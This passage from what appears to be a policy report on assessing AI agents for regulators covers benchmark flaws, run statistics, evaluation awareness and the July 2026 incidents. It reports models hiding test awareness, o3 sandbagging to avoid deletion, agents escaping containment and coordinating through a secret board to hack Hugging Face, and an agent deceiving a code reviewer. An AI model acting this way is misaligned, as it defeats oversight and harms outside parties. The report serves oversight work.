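- the amount of further training, including the data and compute;
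- complete logs of the runs.

The record should also explain why the elicitation effort was sufficient. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests matching elicitation to the resources of people who might misuse the model, leaving a margin for better techniques, and treating results as valid for a limited time. Developers can be vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75% for its justification of elicitation, but noted that the framework didn't specify the assumed resources of attackers or the compute for further training.

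### Broken tasks and leaked answers

A model can fail a task because the task is faulty. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of coding agents, made up of 500 SWE-bench tasks that had each been checked by three experts before its release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers re-examined each of these problems. In one problem, the automatic tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

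The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full set. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and progress had slowed with the best reported score at 80.9%. Flaws in the test therefore probably explain part of the slowdown, which had looked like a limit on the models' ability.

The audit also found contamination: models had seen test material during training. All three models that OpenAI probed, including one each from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions.

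OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an audit combining AI agents with human judgement found 200 of the test's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30%. Outside checks are useful because OpenAI's own models compete on these tests. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

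Faulty tasks can raise scores as well as lower them, because some tests are so lax that an incomplete fix passes. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could earn at most 70 points on the sound tasks, so at least 10 points came from broken ones.

Whether faulty tests lower or raise a system's score can decide a legal case. Suppose the coding assistant passes 45 of 100 tasks, the threshold is 50%, and 30 of the tasks prove to be broken. If it failed all 30 because the tests rejected good work, its score on the sound tasks is 45 out of 70, or 64%. If it passed 15 of the broken tasks because the tests were lax, its score is 30 out of 70, or 43%.

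Leaked answers mostly inflate scores, so they cast doubt on a finding that a capability is present. When a test finds that a capability is absent, the greater danger is that it rejected correct work. To check for this, an official should ask whether a skilled person has solved each task from the same instructions, and have an engineer read a sample of the failures. Testers can check for leaks by writing new, private tasks of similar difficulty. A large drop in score on the new tasks suggests that the model had memorized answers to the old ones.

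### How many runs are enough

A sound test can still mislead if the testers run it only a few times. If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of no success in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 10 runs, $p = 1 - 0.05^{0.1} \approx 0.26$, so a system that never succeeded could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. With 300 runs, the bound falls to 1%. The bound is one-sided because the official only needs to know how high the rate could be.

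The calculation changes if some runs succeed. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. The lower end of its 95% interval is the rate $p_L$ at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate $p_U$ at which three or fewer would:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{10-k} = 0.025 \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{10}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{10-k} = 0.025$$

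Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the model's true success rate. If a law set the threshold at 50%, this result would not show that the model was below it, because a system that succeeded exactly half the time would get three or fewer successes in about 17% of such tests. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten give an interval of about 3% to 56%, so the two results don't show which model is better.

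The number of runs an official should demand depends on the threshold. The table assumes that every run fails.

| Success rate to rule out | Runs needed without a success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

A few test runs can show that a system that never succeeds is below a planning threshold of 50%, but a system close to the threshold needs many more. Even 40 successes in 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to just over 50%, which still includes the threshold. A success rate of 1% matters for an agent that could try to copy itself thousands of times unnoticed, and ten failed attempts are almost no evidence that such an agent is safe.

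These figures assume independent runs, but repeated attempts at one task usually have the same result, as Nguyen and Fithian found. If each of $n/m$ tasks gets $m$ runs, and the results within a task have a correlation of $\rho$, the runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 30 tasks, 10 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, 300 runs are worth about 55. If all of them fail, the upper bound is about 5% instead of 1%. Testers can therefore learn more from new tasks than from further repeats.

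Selective reporting is harder to correct. A system with a true success rate of 20% has an 11% chance of failing all ten tests in a batch. A developer that runs five such batches has a 43% chance of getting at least one with no successes, and could submit only that one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) asks evaluators to report their stopping rule, and a regulator should have it in writing before testing starts. The rule can be flexible, as in a tool released by AISI that keeps running tests where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise enough.

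### Models that recognise a test

These statistics account only for chance, so they do not protect against a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The simplest way to measure this recognition, called evaluation awareness, is to read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and count remarks about being tested. Researchers can also ask the model whether it is being tested and check whether its answers are correct.

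A model can identify evaluations far more often than it discloses doing so. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. An official who saw only the disclosures would think that evaluation awareness was falling.

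Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activity inside the network, to detect when the model represents its situation as a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic used probes and a related method on Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for spoken awareness. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were given different tests, so these rates don't show that Mythos Preview is less aware.

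A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked this by editing o3's reasoning. When they removed remarks about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, so the unedited test had revealed little more than half of the covert behaviour. When they inserted such remarks in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

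A model may also fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien describes a test in which o3 read that high-scoring models would be deleted, worked out the correct chemistry answers and submitted a failing score. This shows that a model can hide an ability when its context gives it a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

Apollo Research argues that evaluators without access to a model's internals must assume that the model is always aware it is being tested and that this materially affects every result. This is close to Cohen's argument that some agents cannot be tested safely. Apollo Research is an evaluator and would benefit from rules that give evaluators more access, but the o3 experiment supports its concern. The experiment also suggests that the problem has limits, because the model still acted covertly in many of the tests it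 recognised, and bad behaviour in a test remains evidence of a bad tendency.

One response is to make tests more realistic. Testers could give the coding assistant real requests from a company's archive, with the original files, tools and errors. However, they can't be sure that they have removed every sign of a test.

Interpretability lets testers measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, as well as how often that awareness occurs. When Anthropic suppressed internal representations of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. If a model behaves the same before and after such a change, the original result deserves more trust. But the change may miss part of the model's awareness or disturb something else, so this evidence is not proof.

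Testers can also check the result of a capability test by training the model further on the task. If a few examples raise its score sharply, the model probably already had the ability. Longer training may teach it something new, so the record should state how many examples the testers used.

O'Brien also recommends stronger monitoring after release, because evidence from ordinary use doesn't depend on a model failing to detect a test. But this evidence arrives only after people have started to rely on the system.

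### What access the testers had

The checks a regulator can make depend on what the developer lets testers see and change. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access covers the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access also lets testers train the model further and see some internal data. White-box access covers the model's full internal workings. The table compares the levels that matter most for concluding that a system lacks a capability.

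| Access | What a clean result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface, with safeguards on | Customers who made these requests did not get the dangerous result | Whether the model could do it without its safeguards |
| A version that rarely refuses, with filters off and its chain of thought visible | The model failed despite this much elicitation | Whether it held back, or would succeed after further training |
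| The same version, with further training | Someone who could retrain the model to this extent would probably fail too | Whether more training or a better method would succeed |
| Internals that testers can read and alter | The result did not appear to depend on the model recognising the test | Abilities and intentions that current methods can't detect |

Testing an AI system through its public interface can show that it has a capability, but it is a poor way to show that it lacks one. A refusal looks like inability, and usage limits may keep testers from running enough tests. Testing a version without safeguards can overstate the product's danger, since that version may do things that no customer could get the product to do. Testers need both versions if regulators want to know how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

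Short deadlines limit what testers can do with their access. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU code suggests 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. If testing runs longer, the developer may change the model before release, in which case the regulator should ask for a short retest of the final version.

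Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Evaluators could leak ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and detailed outputs can reveal its size and architecture. Fuller access to the internals could help someone reconstruct some of its weights. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass one firm's methods to another. Evaluators' own security is imperfect too. In October 2026, AISI published an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

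Charnock and colleagues believe developers can probably control these risks with methods from other industries. Testers can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or in a secure room on its premises. Temporary accounts, records of every action and confidentiality agreements add protection. Some newer techniques would let evaluators run checks without seeing the underlying data, but they are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models. All of this takes staff time, which is a burden for a small developer.

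Security objections are weakest when the developer's own staff have already used the same access. Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators equivalent access unless the developer shows that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. A regulator could adopt that rule and let the developer choose the safest way to provide the access. If the developer still refuses, the regulator should limit its finding to what the testers could check. A clean result from the public interface would then support approving the product with its safeguards, but not releasing the weights, since anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

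## Using documents, incident reports and change records

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but this can't change a permission list its developer keeps out of its reach. Documents and logs therefore give officials evidence that doesn't depend on how realistic a test is. They are better evidence of affordances than of capabilities. A permission list can show that the coding assistant is allowed to edit its own scaffold, but not whether its edits would work.

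### What to request

The table assumes that the regulator has the power to demand these documents.

| Request | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| System design, including step limits and how many copies run together | How long the agent can act without a person, and whether copies can share work | Parts that customers add later |
| Tools, permissions and credentials | What the agent can change, and whether it can reach its own code | Access that it gains through another tool or account |
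| Memory settings | What lasts between sessions, who can write to it, and whether the agent treats notes as instructions | Notes in logs, code and other unofficial places |
| List of people and programs that may change the scaffold, prompts or weights | Whether the agent can modify itself, and who could refuse a change | Approval that is only a formality |
| Logs of those changes | What changed, how often, and how long anyone spent checking it | Changes to files that nobody tracks |
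| A random sample of full run records | How the agent responds to failure, and whether its reports match its actions | Rare behaviour |

An official should compare the settings with the logs to check whether the system ran as the developer intended. For example, the coding assistant's settings may require an engineer to approve every patch. If the log shows that the engineer approved 40 patches of 200 lines in a day, typically 12 seconds after opening each one, nobody was reading them. The draft definition of self-modification treats those changes as made by the assistant.

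*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that a provider's basic task is to list everything its agent does to the outside world, along with the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. It argues that classifying the agent's architecture matters less, because most agents have similar architectures. The paper also describes the "rule of 2", a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority has adopted. Under this rule, an agent without human oversight should not combine all three of reading untrusted material, having access to sensitive data and taking actions that affect people. An official can apply the rule from documents alone. The coding assistant breaks the rule if, without human approval, it can release software while also reading public code libraries and holding the password to a customer database.

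### What developers disclose

Officials who rely on published documents will find large gaps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, including their tools, memory, approval rules and safety tests. It uses public information and developers' corrections, and didn't involve testing the agents. Of its 1,350 entries, 227 (17%) are blank, including 135 (56%) of the 240 on safety. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found ample information about capabilities and little about safety.

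Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent itself. For the rest, an official may find a report on the underlying model, but it leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that make the model an agent. Documents describing approval requirements can also mislead. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval of actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. An official therefore needs the deployment's settings as well as the product manual.

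A blank entry in the index shows only that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, and the developer may have run tests that it never published. They asked every developer for corrections, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A regulator can still use the index to decide what to ask for first. For instance, Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four agents that operate autonomously.

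### The incidents of July 2026

Incidents can reveal abilities that nobody set out to test. During OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, several models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The models had fewer safeguards than usual and communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised.

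METR and Redwood Research, another research group, examined how OpenAI's agents worked together. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents used a secret messaging board to carry out the attack together. This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without authorisation, which testing one agent at a time would have missed. Officials should ask how many copies of an agent run at once and what they can all read or write.

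According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour that led to the breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. An official who had asked OpenAI in June for reports of near misses might have learned of the problem before anyone outside was affected. The outside review by METR and Redwood doesn't settle how clear those signs were because, as Fortune explains, OpenAI asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July.

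The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted cybersecurity exercises with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived the person reviewing it. When someone challenged the agent, it disguised what it had done and considered trying again under another identity. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

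After a setback, the agent kept its aim but changed its method, which is what testers look for when they disrupt a planning task. It also misled people without being told to. But the institute can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed they were part of a fictional exercise. The case is therefore better evidence of what the agent could do than of what it would do in ordinary use.

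One agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. In effect, the agents had a shared memory outside the institute's systems, which an inspector who read only the agents' memory settings would have missed.

### Why a count is not a rate

CPO Magazine's *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests* reports unsanctioned action in "about 1 out of 12 runs". The arithmetic is correct, since 10 of 122 is 8%, but the figure doesn't describe any model.

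| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the institute had run Mythos 5 in every exercise, with the same results, about 26 of the 122 runs would have gone wrong instead of 10. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence of a low rate. If the 44 runs were evenly divided, each of the five models had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

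Even 21% is unreliable as a rate for Mythos 5. The runs weren't independent, because agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. The set-up also made rule-breaking more likely, because in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had proper instructions. AISI says it cannot estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

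Counts from ordinary use have a further problem, because they depend on how hard anyone looks. If an agent runs $n$ times, causes an incident in a share $r$ of runs, and its operator detects and reports a share $d$ of those incidents, the expected count is

$$\text{reports} = n \times r \times d$$

Suppose two firms each run an agent 10,000 times. The first detects and reports 90% of incidents and files 9 reports, while the second detects and reports 5% and files 5. The first firm's agent probably caused about 10 incidents and the second firm's about 100, so a regulator that prioritized firms by number of reports would investigate the wrong one first.

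Public incident databases include only incidents that somebody has published an account of. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of their 30 agents, but 12 had no documented usage monitoring beyond notices about rate limits. A database is therefore most useful for learning what kinds of failure occur. An official can then ask a developer whether its own agent has failed in the same way, and how the developer would detect such a failure. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page on incident reporting, the EU wants its approach to align with the AI Incidents Monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. A common format would make reports easier to combine, but regulators could calculate a rate only if each report also included the number of runs and the monitoring in place.

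### Duties to report

The EU has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models, while California has one duty for frontier developers.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including death, serious harm to health and major disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | Without delay |
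| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent |

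The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gave August 2026 as the expected start of the duty to report serious incidents, but the EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. Providers of the most capable models already have to report under Article 55. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make firms more willing to report.

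California also encourages candour by keeping reports confidential. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain them through records requests, and even the versions sent to legislators and the governor may leave out trade secrets. The Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature its first annual summary of the reports on 1 January 2027, and Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes these summaries as anonymised. Outsiders will therefore struggle to tell whether a developer that reports nothing has had no incidents or has missed them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the consequences of a report are unclear.

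Neither law fits the events of July well. The duties fall on providers and developers, so they don't cover a government institute that sees a model misbehave in its own tests. AISI published its findings by choice. The early signs at OpenAI are a harder problem because a definition based on death or serious disruption excludes them. California's law does cover some harmless cases of deception, but not those in tests designed to provoke it. A regulator that wants earlier warning should ask for separate reports of near misses, such as any case in which an agent left its test environment or used access that nobody had granted it.

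### When a change requires another review

Change records also help an official decide when an earlier review no longer applies. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. After a "substantial modification", it counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

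The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes to such a system's algorithm and performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that this gives providers a strategic choice. The more changes a provider describes in the first assessment, the fewer later changes will require another.

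Schnurr also shows how a planned change to one system can affect another. In his example, a hospital system rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first developer retrains its system on more recent patients, as its plan allows. The ratings now mean something slightly different, so the second system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither developer has made a substantial modification, and no rule clearly requires anyone to review the combination. The same problem will often arise with agents that call other agents.

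The European Commission uses a different test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Its *General FAQ* explains that such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification. The test doesn't apply to the original developer. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Commission treats all of that developer's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

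The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each.

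One example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a change control plan, as the agency noted in its 2021 action plan for AI software. Such a plan suits products that change in versions, because the manufacturer can test each new version before it reaches patients.

### A memory that grows every day

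None of these rules was written for an agent that changes a little with each use. Suppose a hospital has an agent that ranks patients by urgency. The agent saves a note whenever a doctor corrects a ranking, and it reads its notes before ranking the next patient. At 20 notes a day, it has 7,300 after a year. Its developer built it on another company's general-purpose model. It would be high-risk in the EU because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, and it would need the FDA's permission in the United States.

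Under the AI Act, the result depends on what the developer foresaw. Smith's *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which summarises a paper he wrote with Nannini and others, distinguishes adaptation that the provider anticipated and tested, continued training after release, and emergent drift, such as a lasting shift in memory across sessions. The developer of the hospital agent would say that it anticipated the notes, but it did not anticipate that 7,300 of them might lead the agent to rank elderly patients lower. Schnurr holds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, but this works only if someone measures the changes. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

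Regular checks can miss a gradual decline if they compare each result only with the previous one. Suppose the agent ranks 95% of urgent cases correctly at first, and the plan allows a fall of up to one percentage point since the previous monthly check. If accuracy falls by 0.9 points every month, the agent passes all 12 checks and ends the year at 84.2%. Comparing each result with the original 95% would reveal the problem in the second month.

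The developer would have trouble describing this change in an FDA plan. It can say what kind of note the agent will save, but it can't list or validate the notes in advance, and each of 500 hospitals would soon have a different device. The developer could solve this by collecting the doctors' corrections, testing them together and releasing them to every hospital once a month. The agent would then change in versions, like the ultrasound software, but a doctor might have to correct the same mistake for weeks.

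The Commission's compute test fails completely here, because saving a note involves no training. It would hardly do better if the hospital trained the notes into the weights. Suppose the underlying model is Llama 3.1 405B, which took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and the hospital trains it further on 10 million tokens every night. By the rule of thumb $C \approx 6ND$, each night takes

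$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times 10^{7} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

A third of the original total is about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$. Even if the Commission added the nights together, the hospital would need more than 1,400 years to reach it. The test is a sensible way to spare small firms the duties of a model developer, but it doesn't measure how much behaviour has changed.

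The coding assistant could even more easily rewrite its whole scaffold without triggering a new review under any of the three rules. It isn't a medical device, and because it isn't high-risk, it never had a conformity assessment that a later change could invalidate.

A workable rule for agents would need better records. *Spotlight on agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, recommends saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and controls at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and flagging drift beyond a threshold. An official can then load last year's memory and this year's into two copies of the agent and give both the same cases. Nannini and colleagues would also require memory to be bounded, auditable and erasable, partly because privacy law already supports this. A regulator could then order a new review when performance leaves the approved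 range, and an immediate one when the agent gains a permission or loses a restraint, however small the edit. These checks would still miss drift that no measure was designed to detect, so the rule should also set an expiry date for the approval.

### Models used only inside a company

A regulator can use these records only if it knows the system exists. Staufer and colleagues left company-internal agents out of their index, and most duties under the AI Act begin when a provider puts a model or system on the market or into service. Research, testing and development before that point are exempt, except for testing in real-world conditions.

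The exemption is limited, because the European Commission counts a general-purpose model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used its own model to decide on loans would not be exempt. It is less clear whether a laboratory would be exempt if it used an unreleased model to help design the next one. Providers must also tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the $10^{25}$ threshold. This notice may alert the Commission to a model's existence before release, but doesn't reveal what the developer lets the model do in the meantime.

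California covers internal use more directly. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These assessments are exempt from public records requests too. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for developers' disclosures, which only have to explain whether and how they manage such risks. A developer could therefore comply with an assessment that contains little detail.

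Developers have good reasons to want freedom before release. They find dangerous behaviour by running experiments, and requiring approval for each one would delay the tests that a review depends on. A research model may also change every day, so a month-long review would describe a version that no longer existed. Detailed reports on unreleased models would also be valuable to thieves and competitors. Schnurr warns that treating every outside trial of a new model as a market release could burden providers heavily, but also that too generous an exemption would undermine the Act. His paper comes from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, and they supported the series it appeared in.

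The Hugging Face breach is the strongest argument on the other side, because the harm to another company came mainly from a model that OpenAI had not released. Internal models may also be more dangerous than products, since developers often test them with fewer safeguards and give them access to research systems. Any speed-up in AI research would also start with internal models. A review at release would come after any such harm or speed-up had begun.

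The objections are mostly to reviewing each internal model, so a regulator could review the developer's controls instead. The developer would list its internal agents that can reach the internet, hold credentials for shared systems or change training code, and would report near misses involving them. Those agents would need monitoring that can stop a run in progress. AISI had no such monitoring in July. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July.

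## Reaching a decision, with a worked case

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could end the runs within an hour because it was conducting them itself. A regulator that finds the same behaviour in someone else's system needs either a legal power to stop it or the developer's agreement. In Britain and the United States, it mostly has to rely on agreement.

### Who can act now

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a provider. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can ask the provider to reduce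 a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers apply to models, while national authorities supervise most systems. Article 79 lets those authorities investigate a risky system, but they can order its withdrawal only if it breaks one of the Act's requirements, few of which apply outside the high-risk tier.

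The US federal government relies on developers' consent. ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, reports that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation. In California, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. But that law lets large developers describe in their own frameworks how they use outside assessors, so the state can more easily punish a developer for breaking its own commitments than for building a dangerous system.

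AISI has no legal power to demand a model or delay its release. It has tested many leading models because their developers agreed.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would require each developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed private auditor, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The auditor would check that the developer follows its safety framework and that the framework is adequate. A centre in the Commerce Department would license auditors, and could revoke the licence of any that lost their independence or used obsolete methods. Violations of the transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions. Auditors would be immune from claims over losses from a model they had audited, which would make their work easier to insure but remove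 one reason to do it carefully.

For three years, the draft would override state laws aimed specifically at AI model development, probably including much of SB 53. Its prospects are uncertain. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter commentary, that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Bills the current Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

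### A ladder of responses

The AI Act generally has the Commission ask for documents before it tests a model, and a regulator with wider powers could extend this approach to a sequence of five responses. Each would burden a developer chosen by mistake more than the one before, so each should require stronger evidence.

| Response | Evidence that should be enough | Cost to a developer wrongly chosen |
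|---|---|---|
| Notification | The system meets a trigger | An hour or two on a form |
| Documents | The notification leaves a specific question open | Several days of staff time |
| Independent tests | Documents or an incident suggest that the system may meet a legal definition | Weeks of work, and the risks of giving outsiders access |
| Conditions on use | Tests or records show the capability, and the system's affordances give it a way to do harm | Lost features and slower updates |
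| A hold on release or use | Strong evidence of serious harm, and a reason to think that conditions would fail | Lost revenue and stranded customers |

A simple calculation shows how much stronger the evidence should be. Let $p$ be the probability that the concern is justified, $H$ the expected harm if it is, $r$ the share of that harm that a measure would prevent, and $C$ the measure's cost. The measure is worth taking if $prH > C$, or

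$$p > \frac{C}{rH}$$

Suppose the harm would be €10 million. Conditions that cost €0.2 million and prevent 60% of it are worth imposing if $p$ is above 3.3%. A hold costs €3 million and prevents 95%. An official who could impose conditions should compare the hold with those conditions. It prevents a further 35% of the harm, or €3.5 million, for an extra €2.8 million, so it is worth choosing over them only if $p$ is above $2.8/3.5$, or 80%. If the only alternative were to do nothing, the hold would be worthwhile above 32%.

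If the harm were €1 billion instead, the same comparison would favour a hold at any probability above 0.8%. Disputes about holds are therefore often disputes about the size of the harm, which nobody can measure precisely. An official who uses the calculation should at least record the figure that determined the result, so that others can challenge it.

In October 2026, Anthropic promoted a draft bill with a much stricter standard for holds. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software practitioner's commentary, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model. It would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. By the calculation above, even a small chance of harm on that scale can justify a hold, but a judge would probably read "imminent" as requiring a danger that is both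 close and clear.

The responses don't always have to come in order. If an agent is already attacking other companies' servers, the official should stop it first and read the documents later. A refusal to give access should be a reason for a stricter response, since otherwise a developer with something to hide would gain by refusing. Every hold needs an end date and a statement of what evidence would lift it earlier.

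### Who bears the burden of proof

Many results will be inconclusive, such as Claude Mythos Preview's success in three of ten network attacks. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof.

The main proposals differ on who bears the burden of proof. The Sanders and Casar bill would make developers of advanced AI wait for the new department's rules. Anthropic's October draft would have required the government to prove its case in court. The AI Act divides the burden. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to show that the model doesn't belong in the stricter class, but the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation before it can ask for measures against a systemic risk.

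There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which has the logs and the weights and can run more tests. If doubt always favoured developers, they would benefit from weak testing. However, no developer can prove that a capability is absent under all conditions, and a small firm may be unable to afford the attempt. Officials also tend to be blamed more for allowing harm than for blocking useful products, so a regulator that can demand unlimited proof is likely to demand too much.

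A workable rule would divide the burden of proof by stage. The regulator would first have to show that the system meets a trigger and give a specific reason for concern. The developer would then have to prove a limited claim, such as that its agent succeeds in fewer than 5% of runs with a stated budget. If the evidence were still inconclusive after a fixed period, the regulator could keep inexpensive conditions in place. It could order a hold only if the possible harm was very large or the developer had caused the uncertainty by withholding access.

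### Amodei's proposals

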